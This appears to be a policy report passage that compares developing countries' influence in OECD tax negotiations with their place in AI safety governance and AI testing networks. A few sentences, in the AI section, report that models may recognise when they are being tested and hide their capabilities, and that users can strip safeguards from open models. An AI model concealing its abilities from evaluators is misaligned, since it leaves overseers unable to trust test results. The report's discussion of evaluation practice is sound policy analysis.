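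The G24's *Proposal for Addressing Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation* (2019) would have widened the treaty rule on local presence, or "permanent establishment", to include a "significant economic presence". A company would have one if it earned revenue from the country on a sustained basis and met at least one other condition: having a base of local users who supply data, collecting a large volume of content from them, billing in the local currency, running a website in a local language, taking responsibility for delivery, or advertising there continuously. The G24 wanted a minimum revenue to limit paperwork but left the amount open. It had taken the idea of significant economic presence from the OECD's own 2015 report, which listed it as one of three options.

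The second half of the proposal determined how much profit the country could tax. Suppose a video platform with no office in Ghana earns 40 million dollars there in a year, and its worldwide profit margin is 20%. Multiplying the two gives a tax base of 8 million. A formula then divides that base according to where the business has its sales, assets, employees and users:

*Profit taxable in the market country = local revenue × global profit margin × (w<sub>1</sub> × sales + w<sub>2</sub> × assets + w<sub>3</sub> × employees + w<sub>4</sub> × users)*

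Each factor is the share located in the market country, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The G24 did not fix the weights, though it wanted the weight for users to reflect how actively they take part. On one simple reading, the weights are equal and Ghana has all the customers and users behind these sales but none of the staff or servers. The bracket then equals one half, and Ghana can tax 4 million dollars of profit. Under the existing treaty rule, Ghana could tax none of that profit unless the company had a branch there.

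The G24 was careful to present this as an old method. It would apply where a company kept no separate accounts for the country and where the treaty followed the UN model or the pre-2010 OECD model. Both models had allowed countries to apportion profits, and the G24 pointed out that no country had recorded an objection before the OECD dropped the provision. To support taxing profits where the customers are, the group even cited a 1923 League of Nations report by four economists, mainly from creditor nations, which said that oranges on a Californian tree become wealth only when they reach people who want them.

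The G24 suggested a withholding tax for countries that would struggle even with a formula. This tax is taken out of a payment before it reaches the foreign company, so a small tax office can collect it without studying a multinational's worldwide accounts.

The British and American plans started from a smaller share of profit, the "residual" left after each part of a group has received an ordinary ("routine") return for what it does. The British "user participation" plan credited some of the residual to users. Deloitte's *Global Transfer Pricing Alert* (2019) explains that it covered certain highly digital businesses whose users create value by supplying data and content. The American plan concerned "marketing intangibles", such as brands, and would have let the market country tax some or all of the residual profit they produce. Quinones objected that digital businesses do not usually make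 extraordinary profits, so a market country might end up with a share of their losses.

| Plan | Companies covered | Profit the market country could tax |
|---|---|---|
| User participation (Britain) | Certain highly digital businesses | Part of the residual profit, credited to users |
| Marketing intangibles (United States) | Companies with brands and similar assets, digital or not | Some or all of the residual profit from those assets |
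| Significant economic presence (G24) | Any company with sustained local revenue and one further link | A share of all profit on local sales, set by formula |
| Unified Approach (OECD secretariat) | Large consumer-facing businesses with enough local sales | Part of the residual profit, divided by sales, plus a fixed return for marketing and distribution by a local office |

### How the secretariat's draft replaced the G24's

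The OECD opened a public consultation on 13 February 2019, less than four weeks after the date on the G24's paper. According to a summary by the accounting firm EY (2019), the consultation document compared the British and American plans and noted that there had been "some exploration" of significant economic presence. The short interval may partly explain this imbalance, but respondents were still choosing mainly between two detailed plans and a third that was only outlined.

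In May, the members adopted a work programme that kept several options open for the technical groups to study, including the apportionment method that India and others supported, as reported in International Tax Review's *OECD to consider worldwide fractional apportionment*. But the programme also called for an outline of a single solution by January 2020. The OECD's *Secretariat Proposal for a “Unified Approach” under Pillar One*, published in October 2019, said that outline would have to "reduce the number of options available".

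The Unified Approach reduced the three plans to a single draft on which everyone else had to comment. Yet it did not reflect a consensus even among OECD countries, according to International Tax Review's *OECD releases updated proposal on digital era taxation*. The secretariat presented it as a blend of all three plans, but included none of the G24's main technical parts. It based the test of presence on sales and dropped the four-factor formula and the withholding tax.

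In January the G24 was promoting its own paper, but by November it was commenting on one written by others. In its reply, the G24 (2019) called the method too complicated for many developing countries. It argued that a country with many of a company's users would still get none of the company's ordinary profit unless the company had an office there, and that early figures suggested "minimal" extra revenue for developing countries. It wanted the turnover threshold for applying the rules to a group set no higher than 500 million euros, since a higher one would exempt more companies. It closed with the hope that every member would feel it was "actually, and not notionally" taking part on an equal footing.

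The G24 was also weaker inside the Inclusive Framework than its name suggests. Argentina refused to endorse the group's reply. By the G24's own count, only 16 of the 27 countries it spoke for belonged to the framework, and Ghana, one of the three countries that had led the original proposal, did not.

One of the people who wrote the proposal later told interviewers that the result was "very far away from what I would call a victory", but saw two lasting effects. The first was Amount B, a simplified way of pricing local marketing and distribution. An OECD official who helped draft the Unified Approach said that Amount B "simply would not have been there without developing country influence". This is fairly good evidence because it comes from a drafter and concerns a particular provision, although OECD staff also have a reason to show that inclusion works. Amount B responded to an older demand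 for simpler rules and was not in the G24's January paper.

The second effect was that G24 negotiators began to receive calls and papers in advance, because the secretariat now had to know what they would object to. In one case that an OECD official described as typical, the first three calls about a new idea went to the United States, India and Nigeria. India and Nigeria are developing countries, but neither is small. Another official doubted that the proposal would have reached the G24's ministers if India had not been chairing the group.

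*Beyond the Two Pillar Proposals* (Cobham, Das and colleagues, 2023) makes the more generous claim that the later two-pillar measures accept the G24's approach in principle. But the British and American plans shared much of that principle. According to International Tax Review's *G20/OECD work*, all three plans allowed a country to tax a company with no physical presence there, and all three looked at the profits of the whole business. Only the G24 wanted a formula for dividing total profit, and that part disappeared.

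### What counts as AI safety

Governments still disagree about how to define the problem AI poses. At Bletchley Park and in the Call for Control of September 2026, they focused on dangers from frontier models. The New Delhi Declaration is broader. It had 92 signatory countries by March, according to a May 2026 policy brief by the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries. Safety falls mainly under "secure and trusted AI", one of the declaration's seven themes. The others are access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems.

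The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) tried to cover both subjects in its preliminary report. It warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and might hide what they can do. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. But the Panel gives equal space to work, health, schools, human rights, child safety and the environment. It estimates that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries into sexual deepfakes.

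Some of the Panel's findings belong to both agendas. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A swindler in East Africa might use AI to commit mobile-money fraud in a local language, and safeguards designed elsewhere may not account for this. The Panel also defines the AI divide as a gap in both access to AI and the capacity to influence it.

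Eight of the Panel's 40 members come from African countries, so its report is better evidence of a shared agenda than a declaration from a few governments would be. Yet Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the Panel's definition of AI to wording from the OECD and the EU's AI Act. He argues that the Panel's revision further obscures the role of the people who build these systems, and he expects the definition to shape policy for years.

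African governments mostly put economic development ahead of any risk. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They read each document in full and graded by hand its tone and how much weight it gives to development and to safety. They also graded how specific the strategies are about institutions and enforcement.

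All 14 strategies scored "high" for development. On safety, only Nigeria and Morocco scored "high", while Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia scored "low". The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks, and found little sustained attention to "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals.

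These grades are rough and depend on which documents one reads. Ethiopia's strategy scores "medium-high" on safety, while its speeches score "low". The two categories also exaggerate the distance between African governments and frontier researchers. Cybersecurity counts as proximate even though it is one of the main subjects of frontier evaluations, and few of those evaluations measure dependence on foreign technology, which counts as structural. The sample leaves out most African states, which have no AI strategy. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that those governments give safety even less attention.

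The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens similarly, calling AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The first six of its seven requests are for national control over training data, money for infrastructure, partnerships to build skills, technology transfer, open-source AI, and rules that work together without being uniform. The seventh is for developing countries to have a substantive part in setting standards, "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". The statement does not mention pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control. However, the South Centre's members include African, Asian and Latin American states, and a joint statement tends to keep only what all of them can accept, so some governments may worry more about frontier risks than this one suggests.

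In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offered a reason for the different ranking. It argued that the Global South's main AI risks come from long-standing patterns of extraction and exclusion, and much less from the system failures that preoccupy richer countries. Contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines, for example, review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, often with little or no counselling. A government that hears from those workers will understandably see their working conditions as a safety problem, although testing a finished model would not reveal them.

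### Would a wider agenda help or dilute?

Supporters of a wide agenda can point to the New Delhi summit, where frontier companies and Indian developers committed to strengthening evaluations across languages and cultures. This begins to address the objection that a model can pass every test in English and still fail in Hausa. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies report on their own progress. India is also a large emerging market, so its experience is weak evidence of what a lower-income host could obtain. Still, it seems unlikely that a meeting on pathogens alone would have produced the same commitment.

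The case against a broad agenda is that it would take attention from safety and make mandatory tests harder to negotiate. Few people can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen, and a body that also handles jobs, data ownership and electricity will have less time for their work. A government that dislikes mandatory tests can sign a declaration about access to computing power instead and still claim to have acted on AI. The summits' shift away from safety after 2023 is consistent with this concern, although wider participation was only one cause.

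The digital tax talks suggest that powerful states can make an agenda drift without any help from newcomers. In Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (2026), Jefferson VanderWolk, a former OECD tax official, argues that the talks suffered from "mission creep". Governments never agreed on what was wrong, and a project about digital companies ended up covering all very large and profitable groups. By his account, that broadening followed American pressure in 2021. The G24 had asked for a similarly broad scope in 2019, but the change came when the United States wanted it.

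The Scientific Panel has a broad mandate and has so far still paid attention to the worst dangers. Its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is about the risk of humans losing control of AI agents. However, the Panel writes assessments and does not need any government's consent, so its experience may not carry over to a body that negotiates rules.

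The danger of dilution also depends on what newcomers want to add. Running a pathogen test in Hausa takes extra testers but doesn't change the test's purpose. A fund for computing power needs money and different ministries, and governments can negotiate it separately. Open models are harder because the two agendas conflict. The South Centre wants to promote them so that countries can adapt AI to local needs without depending on one supplier. The Scientific Panel recognises that advantage, since no company can revoke a model that a country has already downloaded. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can neither see nor stop the misuse. A standard that restricted the release of the most dangerous models would protect people everywhere, but it would most disadvantage countries with no model of their own.

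Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that frontier safety is a luxury for countries that have already developed. They argue that disinformation and surveillance are already problems in Africa, and that each contract and data centre adds to a dependence on foreign systems that becomes hard to reverse. No African parliament can regulate the concentration of AI power alone, so the continent needs a part in making international rules more than it needs another domestic strategy. The Scientific Panel adds that the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it is less able to cope with the damage. A pathogen or a cyberattack on a hospital would do more harm where there are fewer doctors and engineers to respond.

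The argument is more persuasive about interests than about priorities. If a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, people in Zambia benefit even if their government spent nothing on the negotiations. A ministry with a handful of specialists might sensibly leave pathogen risks to others and assign its own people to fraud or jobs. But others will then decide which languages the tests cover and who sees the results. Kenya and South Africa have already taken a different view. Both signed the Call for Control, and Iluobe and Selvan had earlier classed them as "governance advocates" based on their speeches.

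Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* advises African delegations to arrive at the UN with a coordinated position and to insist on the African Union's AI strategy as a reference point. The G24's experience supports submitting a text before a secretariat has merged the options. But the Union's strategy was not written as a testing standard, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration have already agreed to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models. Unless African governments soon write their own proposal for evaluating these models, they will be commenting on the Paris group's draft.

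## Who does the technical work

A country can change a rule by commenting on a draft that others wrote, but it needs specialists who can identify problems in the draft and attend the discussions. In international tax, technical officials settle much of the wording before any minister sees it.

### How a draft moves through the OECD

The OECD's secretariat, its permanent staff in Paris, usually writes the first draft of a tax rule. The draft goes to a working party, a group of national experts on one subject, such as tax treaties (Working Party 1) or transfer pricing (Working Party 6). The OECD's *Background Brief Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2017) explains that working parties meet two to four times a year, usually in Paris, and agree on texts by consensus. They report to the Committee on Fiscal Affairs, which becomes the Inclusive Framework when all the members attend. Senior officials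 there can approve a text, discuss what the experts could not resolve, or send the text back.

Smaller groups guide this process. Each working party elects a chair and a bureau, a few officials who plan its work with the secretariat. A steering group of 24 people, half from OECD members and half from other countries, usually brokers the politically sensitive compromises. The members elect the steering group, but the secretariat strongly influences the choice and looks for capable people from a range of regions.

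Suppose a lower-income country has two officials who handle international tax, and the secretariat circulates a draft on pricing loans within company groups. One of them has to read it, probably in English. If she works in French or Portuguese, a translation may come late or not at all. She then has to estimate how the rule would affect her country's revenue. The OECD (2021) acknowledged in a report to the G20's finance ministers that countries with small tax staffs may struggle to do this. Next she needs money for a flight to Paris. The treaty experts may be meeting that month too, and her only colleague is busy auditing a mining company.

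If a developing country's expert stays at home, the working party can agree on the text without her. Her superior could still object when it reaches the full membership, but by then the experts from other countries have made their compromises and moved on to the next draft. Even experts who attend may have too little time to prepare. One negotiator from an emerging market told researchers, "I was sometimes reading a document on the plane", and still had to run a department at home during the meetings.

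The pace of meetings makes all this harder. According to the OECD (2020), the steering group and working parties held almost 70 days of mostly virtual meetings between February and November 2020, or roughly one working day in three. A country with two specialists has to miss some of these meetings, while a large finance ministry can divide them among several teams.

### Who was in the room

The best evidence on participation comes from Corlin Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina's *At the Table, Off the Menu* (2020). They interviewed 48 negotiators, policymakers and other experts in late 2019 and 2020. The OECD's secretariat also gave them attendance records for 2015–2019 so they could find people who had been in the room when a text changed.

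Countries outside the OECD made up almost 75% of the Inclusive Framework's members but less than 25% of the people at working party meetings. Countries outside both the OECD and the G20 made up 67% of the members and 11% of the attendees. The average OECD or G20 member therefore sent about 16 times as many people as the average member outside both groups. The 11% includes officials from wealthy financial centres, and in 2019 only 5.4% of attendees represented lower-income countries, or one or two people in a room of 30. Nigeria was the only country outside the OECD and the G20 with an official on any working party's bureau.

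The interviews are consistent with the attendance records, which can overstate a rich country's influence because it might send five officials to make one argument. In a brief on the project, Corlin Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina describe most members as fairly silent and conclude that the framework's expansion made little difference to how many lower-income countries attended the meetings where the technical work happens.

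They also found that many governments had never planned to influence the standards. Some joined for technical help or prestige, and others because the European Union coerced them. Such a government may be absent from the technical work because it already has the help or prestige it wanted, or because it only wanted to avoid punishment. The second case is hardly better than exclusion, since that government is a rule-taker by its own account.

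Meetings moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, which provided a rough test of how much travel costs limit participation. The OECD's figures show that more than 60 lower-income members took part in each full meeting that year, compared with fewer than 40 in 2019, although its count includes some financial centres and some OECD and G20 members. Participation in the working groups barely changed. Developing countries' share of attendees in the group on the digital economy rose from 34% to 38%, and their participation in Working Party 1 fell. The comparison is imperfect because officials were also busy with the pandemic, but it suggests that paying for flights would raise attendance at the full meetings and do much less for the technical ones. The OECD drew a similar conclusion.

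Leadership has since become somewhat broader. In September 2025 the steering group had co-chairs from Britain and Jamaica, and members from Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia (OECD, 2025). However, of the 12 associate members listed, four came from G20 countries and three from Jersey, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The OECD's *Committee on Fiscal Affairs* page lists only officials from OECD countries on the parent committee's bureau.

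### The "sixth method", a success that mostly belonged to others

To find out whether lower-income countries had changed anything, the three researchers collected every specific claim of developing-country influence they could find. This gave them seven OECD cases and one UN case for comparison. For each, they read the drafts and comments and asked participants what had happened. Because they started from claimed successes, the sample can show how influence works but not how often attempts fail.

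One claim concerned the "sixth method", the Latin American practice of pricing commodity exports from public market quotations. Suppose a mine sells 10,000 tonnes of copper to a trading company in the same group, based in a low-tax country. The mine records a price of $8,000 a tonne on a day when the market quotes $9,000. Its taxable profit falls by $10 million, and a country with a 30% tax rate loses $3 million. Under the sixth method, a tax official uses the quoted price, without a dispute over the arm's-length price.

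In a 2015 presentation, ATAF's research director said the organisation had already made a "significant impact" on the new standards, and cited the sixth method as an example. Participants in the talks gave most of the credit to Argentina and other emerging markets. "The push mainly came from the BRICS", said one official from a lower-income country.

The dates support that official's account. The OECD published its draft in December 2014, and ATAF and several of its members first attended as observers the next month. The draft was mainly a response to laws that emerging markets had already passed. It referred to separate work by the OECD and the World Bank on practical tools for the problems of lower-income countries. An official from an OECD country said the text had become "very watered down" by the time the working party finished. It lacked the simplicity that had made the method attractive.

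ATAF's staff recalled playing a larger part, saying they had helped build the alliance of resource-rich countries and had submitted wording. Other participants credited any African contribution to the South African delegate, who had been attending since 2013. African interviewees saw the result as mostly symbolic, though it might help a tax office in a dispute with a company. ATAF put the OECD's version into the model legislation it offers its members, but those members did not adopt it in their own laws.

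### How African officials changed one sentence

Three years later, African officials did change a text. The dispute was about the Authorised OECD Approach (AOA), a method for foreign companies' branches that the OECD had added to its model treaty in 2010. The AOA treats a branch and its head office almost as if they were separate companies that charge each other market prices.

In a simplified case, a foreign engineering company has a branch in Kenya that earns $10 million before charges from head office. The branch uses software that head office developed, and the branch's share of the development cost was $1 million. Under the older method, the branch deducts that $1 million and Kenya can tax $9 million. Under the AOA, head office can charge the branch what an unrelated company would pay for the software, perhaps $4 million, which leaves Kenya $6 million to tax. The AOA therefore tends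 to favour the countries where multinationals have their headquarters. The OECD promoted it so eagerly that one official from a lower-income country compared the effort to missionaries seeking converts in Africa.

In 2016 the OECD began to write new guidance on how much of a company's profit belongs to a branch. Many African countries had never accepted the Authorised OECD Approach, and guidance that assumed it could hurt them. Richer countries could cite the guidance when negotiating treaties, and companies could cite it in court, since judges often treat OECD guidance as authoritative even in countries that had no part in writing it.

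African delegates raised the problem early, without success. When the working party was about to approve the text, they jointly withheld their consent, and the chair had to suspend the discussion while the two sides talked. The final guidance, published in 2018, includes a statement that it does not "extend the application" of the AOA to countries that have not adopted it in their treaties or laws.

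This is unusually good evidence of influence because the change was to a particular sentence, came straight after the objection, and was not what the larger OECD members wanted. According to an interviewee from an international organisation, a delegate from a smaller developed country came up afterwards and said that their country had made the same objection, lost, and given up. The researchers also looked for other explanations, but found no sign that politicians had intervened. The AOA mattered too much to the larger OECD countries to be an easy concession, and the African countries could not rely on the size of their markets.

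It was still a defensive victory, because the sentence preserved existing law in countries that had rejected the AOA. Nobody has shown how much revenue it saved them. A capital-exporting country can still ask for the AOA in its next treaty with Ghana or Zambia, but it can no longer claim that the guidance already requires it.

### Four routes to influence

*At the Table, Off the Menu* identifies four ways lower-income countries got results. One is association, which means supporting something a more powerful state already wants. Its weakness is that the powerful state also decides what compromise to accept.

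Anticipation means that the secretariat or another government allows for developing countries' needs before they ask. After the G24 made its own digital tax proposal, its negotiators began to receive calls and papers in advance. Anticipation takes little effort from a small delegation, but it depends on the drafters expecting an objection, and they have less reason to expect one from a country that never attends.

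Countries can also collaborate, as the African delegates did over the AOA. Some negotiators acquire authority of their own. An OECD official said the secretariat phoned the Indian and Nigerian delegates about new ideas "because they're smart". Other officials listen to such negotiators because of what they know, even if their countries' markets are small. But if they retire or change jobs, their successors will have to earn that attention again.

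Under the strict definition, association and anticipation are doubtful examples of influence unless the smaller country's support or likely objection made a difference. Collaboration and personal authority are easier to trace. They are also closely connected, because the African bloc needed a few people who knew the AOA well enough to argue about it and could speak for the others.

### How ATAF prepares its negotiators

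ATAF built such a group through its Cross-Border Taxation Technical Committee, which grew out of a small team that began studying the BEPS project in about 2013. *ATAF@15* (Parry and Marais, 2024) describes how each member researched a topic and taught it to the others, guided by an experienced adviser. They worked out common positions as they went. In 2014, Nigeria joined the Committee on Fiscal Affairs as an observer representing ATAF, and its delegate had to master years of earlier argument quickly. At first, other countries ignored the Africans' proposals.

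The committee meets before important working party and steering group meetings to agree on a position. Only a few of its members go to Paris regularly, but they speak with a mandate from all of ATAF's members (38 at the time of the interviews). One official from a lower-income country explained that you can speak up for absent colleagues because "you know what other African countries are thinking". This means that a country with two officials and five meetings to cover does not have to follow everything itself.

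ATAF also works between negotiations. At a two-day meeting in March 2026, its members heard what the OECD's working parties were doing, received a technical note on changes to the global minimum tax, and revised ATAF's model treaty (ATAF, 2026). The model treaty gives a small finance ministry African wording to start from when a richer country sends a draft. In January, officials had met in Nairobi to align their positions before UN tax talks in February, according to ATAF's *Strengthening Africa's Voice in Global Tax Negotiations* (2026).

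Committee members stay long enough to become good at the work. Mercy Mbithi of the Kenya Revenue Authority joined in 2018, worked on ATAF's OECD negotiations over dispute resolution, and became chair in 2022 (ATAF, 2022). Her predecessor, Aboubakar Nacanabo, went to ATAF's secretariat and later became Burkina Faso's economy minister. Careers like his spread knowledge and contacts, but they also leave the committee with fewer experienced negotiators.

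Parry and Marais credit ATAF with other changes to the transfer pricing guidelines, including a worked example that lets a country split the total profit from an agricultural commodity with a foreign buyer. Both have ties to ATAF, which Marais helped set up and whose early programmes Parry supported from the OECD. But they also record defeats, as well as resistance from some developed countries to ATAF's place on the steering group. ATAF's reach within Africa also has limits. The 60 experts at its technical committee meetings in May 2026 came from 15 countries, according to ATAF's meeting report (2026), about a third of the 44 members that Parry and Marais counted in 2024.

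### The OECD's more favourable account

The OECD's 2021 report, which drew on consultations with about 675 officials from 155 jurisdictions, said that developing countries had played "a vital role" in shaping the two-pillar agreement, in contrast to the original BEPS package. The report presented ATAF's committee as a model for how they could do this. In May 2021, ATAF had sent the Inclusive Framework its own proposal for Pillar One, which moves some taxing rights to countries where a company has its customers. The OECD found much of that proposal in the agreement that 134 members endorsed that July.

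The strongest evidence of ATAF's influence is the lower threshold for how much a company must sell in a country before that country can tax it. The threshold fell from 5 million euros to 1 million, and to 250,000 for small economies. This change is specific, and it helps small countries in a way that no large one needed. The OECD also credited ATAF with the agreement's broad scope, but the United States had pushed for that too, so ATAF's part in it is harder to establish.

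The OECD and the three researchers disagree less than their tone suggests. The OECD quoted the researchers' attendance figures without disputing them. It conceded that developing countries had often only reacted to other countries' positions, and that only a few consistently attended technical meetings. The researchers reported modest successes and signs of progress. Their records end in 2019, before most of the bargaining over the two pillars, so both accounts could be right about the periods they cover. Even by the OECD's account, the gains after 2019 owed a lot to one well-prepared regional organisation, and lower-income countries elsewhere had no organisation as strong.

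### The network of AI testing institutes

The closest equivalent to a working party in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It brings together government institutes that test AI models or study how to test them. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only developing country.

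Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of measurement. Members have also tested models together, including in a 2025 exercise that covered ten languages, one of them Kiswahili.

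The network cannot make binding rules, but it describes how a competent tester should work. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the first points of agreement. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, report how uncertain the results are and make the main findings readable for non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

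Members completed their first full guidance document when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It advises outside testers on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the guidance builds most notably on a publication by the US standards institute, NIST. Institutes from Singapore, Canada and France, but not Kenya, wrote accompanying papers on questions the members had left open.

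Kenya may still have influence. It may have pressed for the point about languages, although Singapore, Japan and France also had reasons to want it. But the division of work resembles the OECD's before 2015, when a small group with the most specialists wrote the methods and one or two others sat in. The guidance may also be used well beyond the ten members, because the network wrote it for the growing number of outside organisations that test AI models.

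### What it takes to evaluate a frontier model

Evaluating a model well takes more than asking it questions. To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, for example, testers might build a copy of the network, give the model the tools a hacker would use, and let it try many times. A model that fails with a simple instruction may succeed with better tools or more time, so a careless tester can declare a dangerous model safe. Bringing out a model's best performance is called capability elicitation. Testers must also read the records of each attempt to check that the model's successes and failures reflect its ability.

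| What testers need | Can money or training supply it? |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Partly. Anyone can download an open model or pay to use a released one, but early or unrestricted access needs the developer's consent or a law |
| Computing power | Mostly. A government or donor can buy it |
| Specialists | Yes, but over years, and only if they stay |
| Security clearance for dangerous material | No. The government that holds the material decides whom to trust |

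Computing power is the simplest requirement for testing AI agents. If a tester gives an agent 200 tasks, runs each ten times because the results vary, and pays $5 a run, one round costs $10,000. Testers must pay for another round whenever they change the tools or instructions, and they usually need several. A lower-income government could afford a few such studies a year, or a donor could pay for them.

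Specialists are harder to find. A government can train a programmer to run standard tests in a few months, but elicitation takes practice, and AI companies can pay far more than a ministry. Iluobe and Selvan, who studied African AI strategies, suspect that the safety language in those strategies already goes beyond what the institutions behind it could carry out. ATAF could build on the knowledge of tax collectors, whom every country already employed, but few countries employ anyone to test AI models.

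Access to models depends on power as well as skill. A tester who uses the public version of a model will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. She needs a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do if someone removed them, and she needs it before release to prevent harm. However well trained she is, the developer will not share that version unless it sees some benefit or has a legal duty to do so.

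Security clearance raises a similar problem. Test questions that reveal whether a model can help with a biological weapon are dangerous in themselves, and publishing them would let developers train on the answers. AISI reports that Canada's institute therefore recommends openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. A government will usually share such material only with people it has vetted, from countries it trusts, so many countries will have to accept results they cannot check on the gravest dangers. International tax has no close equivalent, since a determined official could at least read every draft and do the calculations.

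A country can form a useful opinion about the rules without repeating every test. Kenyan testers could check whether a model helps a scammer write convincing mobile-money messages in Swahili. They would need an ordinary paid account, a modest budget, some fraud investigators and native speakers. Such a team could follow the advice of France's institute to settle first what decision the results will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show a problem. The African delegates who changed the AOA guidance did so without rebuilding the OECD's transfer pricing system, because they understood one document well enough to see which sentence they needed.

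### What an AI counterpart of ATAF would do

An African organisation for AI testing could copy much of ATAF's routine. Officials from about a dozen countries would divide up the network's drafts, teach each other what they had learned and agree on a position before each meeting. Kenya could then speak for all of them, as Nigeria did for ATAF in 2014. Afterwards the group would send its members a short note on what had changed and how they might respond at home.

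The group would do best to start with narrow targets. On languages and cultures, the network's points of agreement include only that testing "may require multilingual and multicultural evaluations". The group could propose that testers cover the main languages of every large market where a developer sells the model, and include a set of tested examples in Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The examples would matter as much as the wording, because they would show that the test is practical and because few people outside Africa could produce them. The network plans further guidance with particular attention to AI agents, so cases of agents committing fraud through African payment systems would also be useful.

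Such a group could also write its own model text, as ATAF has done for treaties. For example, it could write a page of questions for a health ministry to ask a developer before buying an AI system, about which languages were tested, who did the testing and what went wrong. This would help the ministry even if the group never changed the wording of an international rule.

The comparison has limits. Over the AOA, African officials were defending laws and treaties their countries already had, and they could hold up an agreement that needed their consent. Most African countries have no testing rules to defend and no seat in the network. Kenya could object to a text, but the other nine could publish it under their own names. The group's influence would therefore depend almost entirely on being right and on knowing things the others need to know.

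It would also have less time. ATAF's committee took about four years to go from its first lessons on BEPS to the change in the AOA guidance, while the testing network produced its first full guidance 20 months after its founding. Someone would also have to pay for the experts. Parry and Marais warn that an organisation with few funders risks capture by one of them. ATAF has relied on funding from rich countries' governments, whose officials it faced in negotiations in Paris. In AI, some of the most likely donors are the companies whose models the group would be testing.

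## How decisions are taken: consensus at the OECD, votes at the UN

Even a well-prepared delegation needs leverage over other governments when a text comes up for approval. The OECD's Inclusive Framework decides by consensus, which in principle lets every member object. At the UN, a majority can outvote objectors, and African governments have been trying since 2022 to move the writing of tax rules there.

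### The right to object and the power to stop a deal

In bodies that decide by consensus, the chair usually asks whether anyone objects and treats silence as agreement, without counting votes. This can take seconds. In UN Transcripts' *(7th meeting) Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025), the chair of a tax committee asks whether the members wish to adopt a draft, says "I hear no objection. It is so decided", and moves to the next item.

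A government that stays silent may support the draft, be indifferent to it or not have read it. Suppose 140 members consider a text. Twelve speak in favour, three object mildly and the rest say nothing. The chair can announce a consensus of 140, although only 15 governments have expressed a view. In the Inclusive Framework, the steering group has usually settled the difficult points by this stage, so a late objection threatens a deal that more powerful governments have already made.

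Every member may object, which gives it a formal veto, but the veto is usable only if the others would rather change the text than go ahead without the objector. The United States has a usable veto in corporate tax because many of the largest multinationals are American, and an agreement on taxing them is worth much less without US participation. A lower-income country rarely has a usable veto by itself, but African delegates gained one in the dispute over the Authorised OECD Approach by objecting together.

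Objecting can also be uncomfortable. The officials Cadzow and colleagues interviewed showed considerable goodwill towards the OECD's secretariat, but also some frustration that it bypassed negotiators and approached politicians directly. A negotiator who resists a clause in Paris may then have to defend herself to her minister, who may know much more about the country's relations with OECD members than about the clause.

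### Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refuse

On 8 October 2021, the Inclusive Framework finalised its statement on the two-pillar solution, which was to move some taxing rights to market countries and set a minimum tax of 15%. Of the framework's 140 members, 136 endorsed the statement. Mauritania joined in November and also endorsed it, bringing the total to 137 of 141, according to THISDAY's *Nigeria Opts Out of Global Tax Deal, Cites Economic Impact* (2022). Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused, and the OECD went ahead without them.

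That December, Nigeria's finance minister explained her government's reasons in *Statement by Mrs. (Dr.) Zainab Shamsuna Ahmed* (Ahmed, 2021). She said that Nigeria had committed "enormous resources" to the talks and raised its concerns at every stage, but that the other negotiators had ignored most of them. She also said the deal did not represent a consensus, which is true if consensus means that nobody objects. France's delegate later used a looser definition at the UN, arguing that consensus differs from unanimity and need not let a single state paralyse the work. Under that definition, somebody has to judge which objections are serious enough to stop a text, and in 2021 the objections of four developing countries were evidently not judged serious enough.

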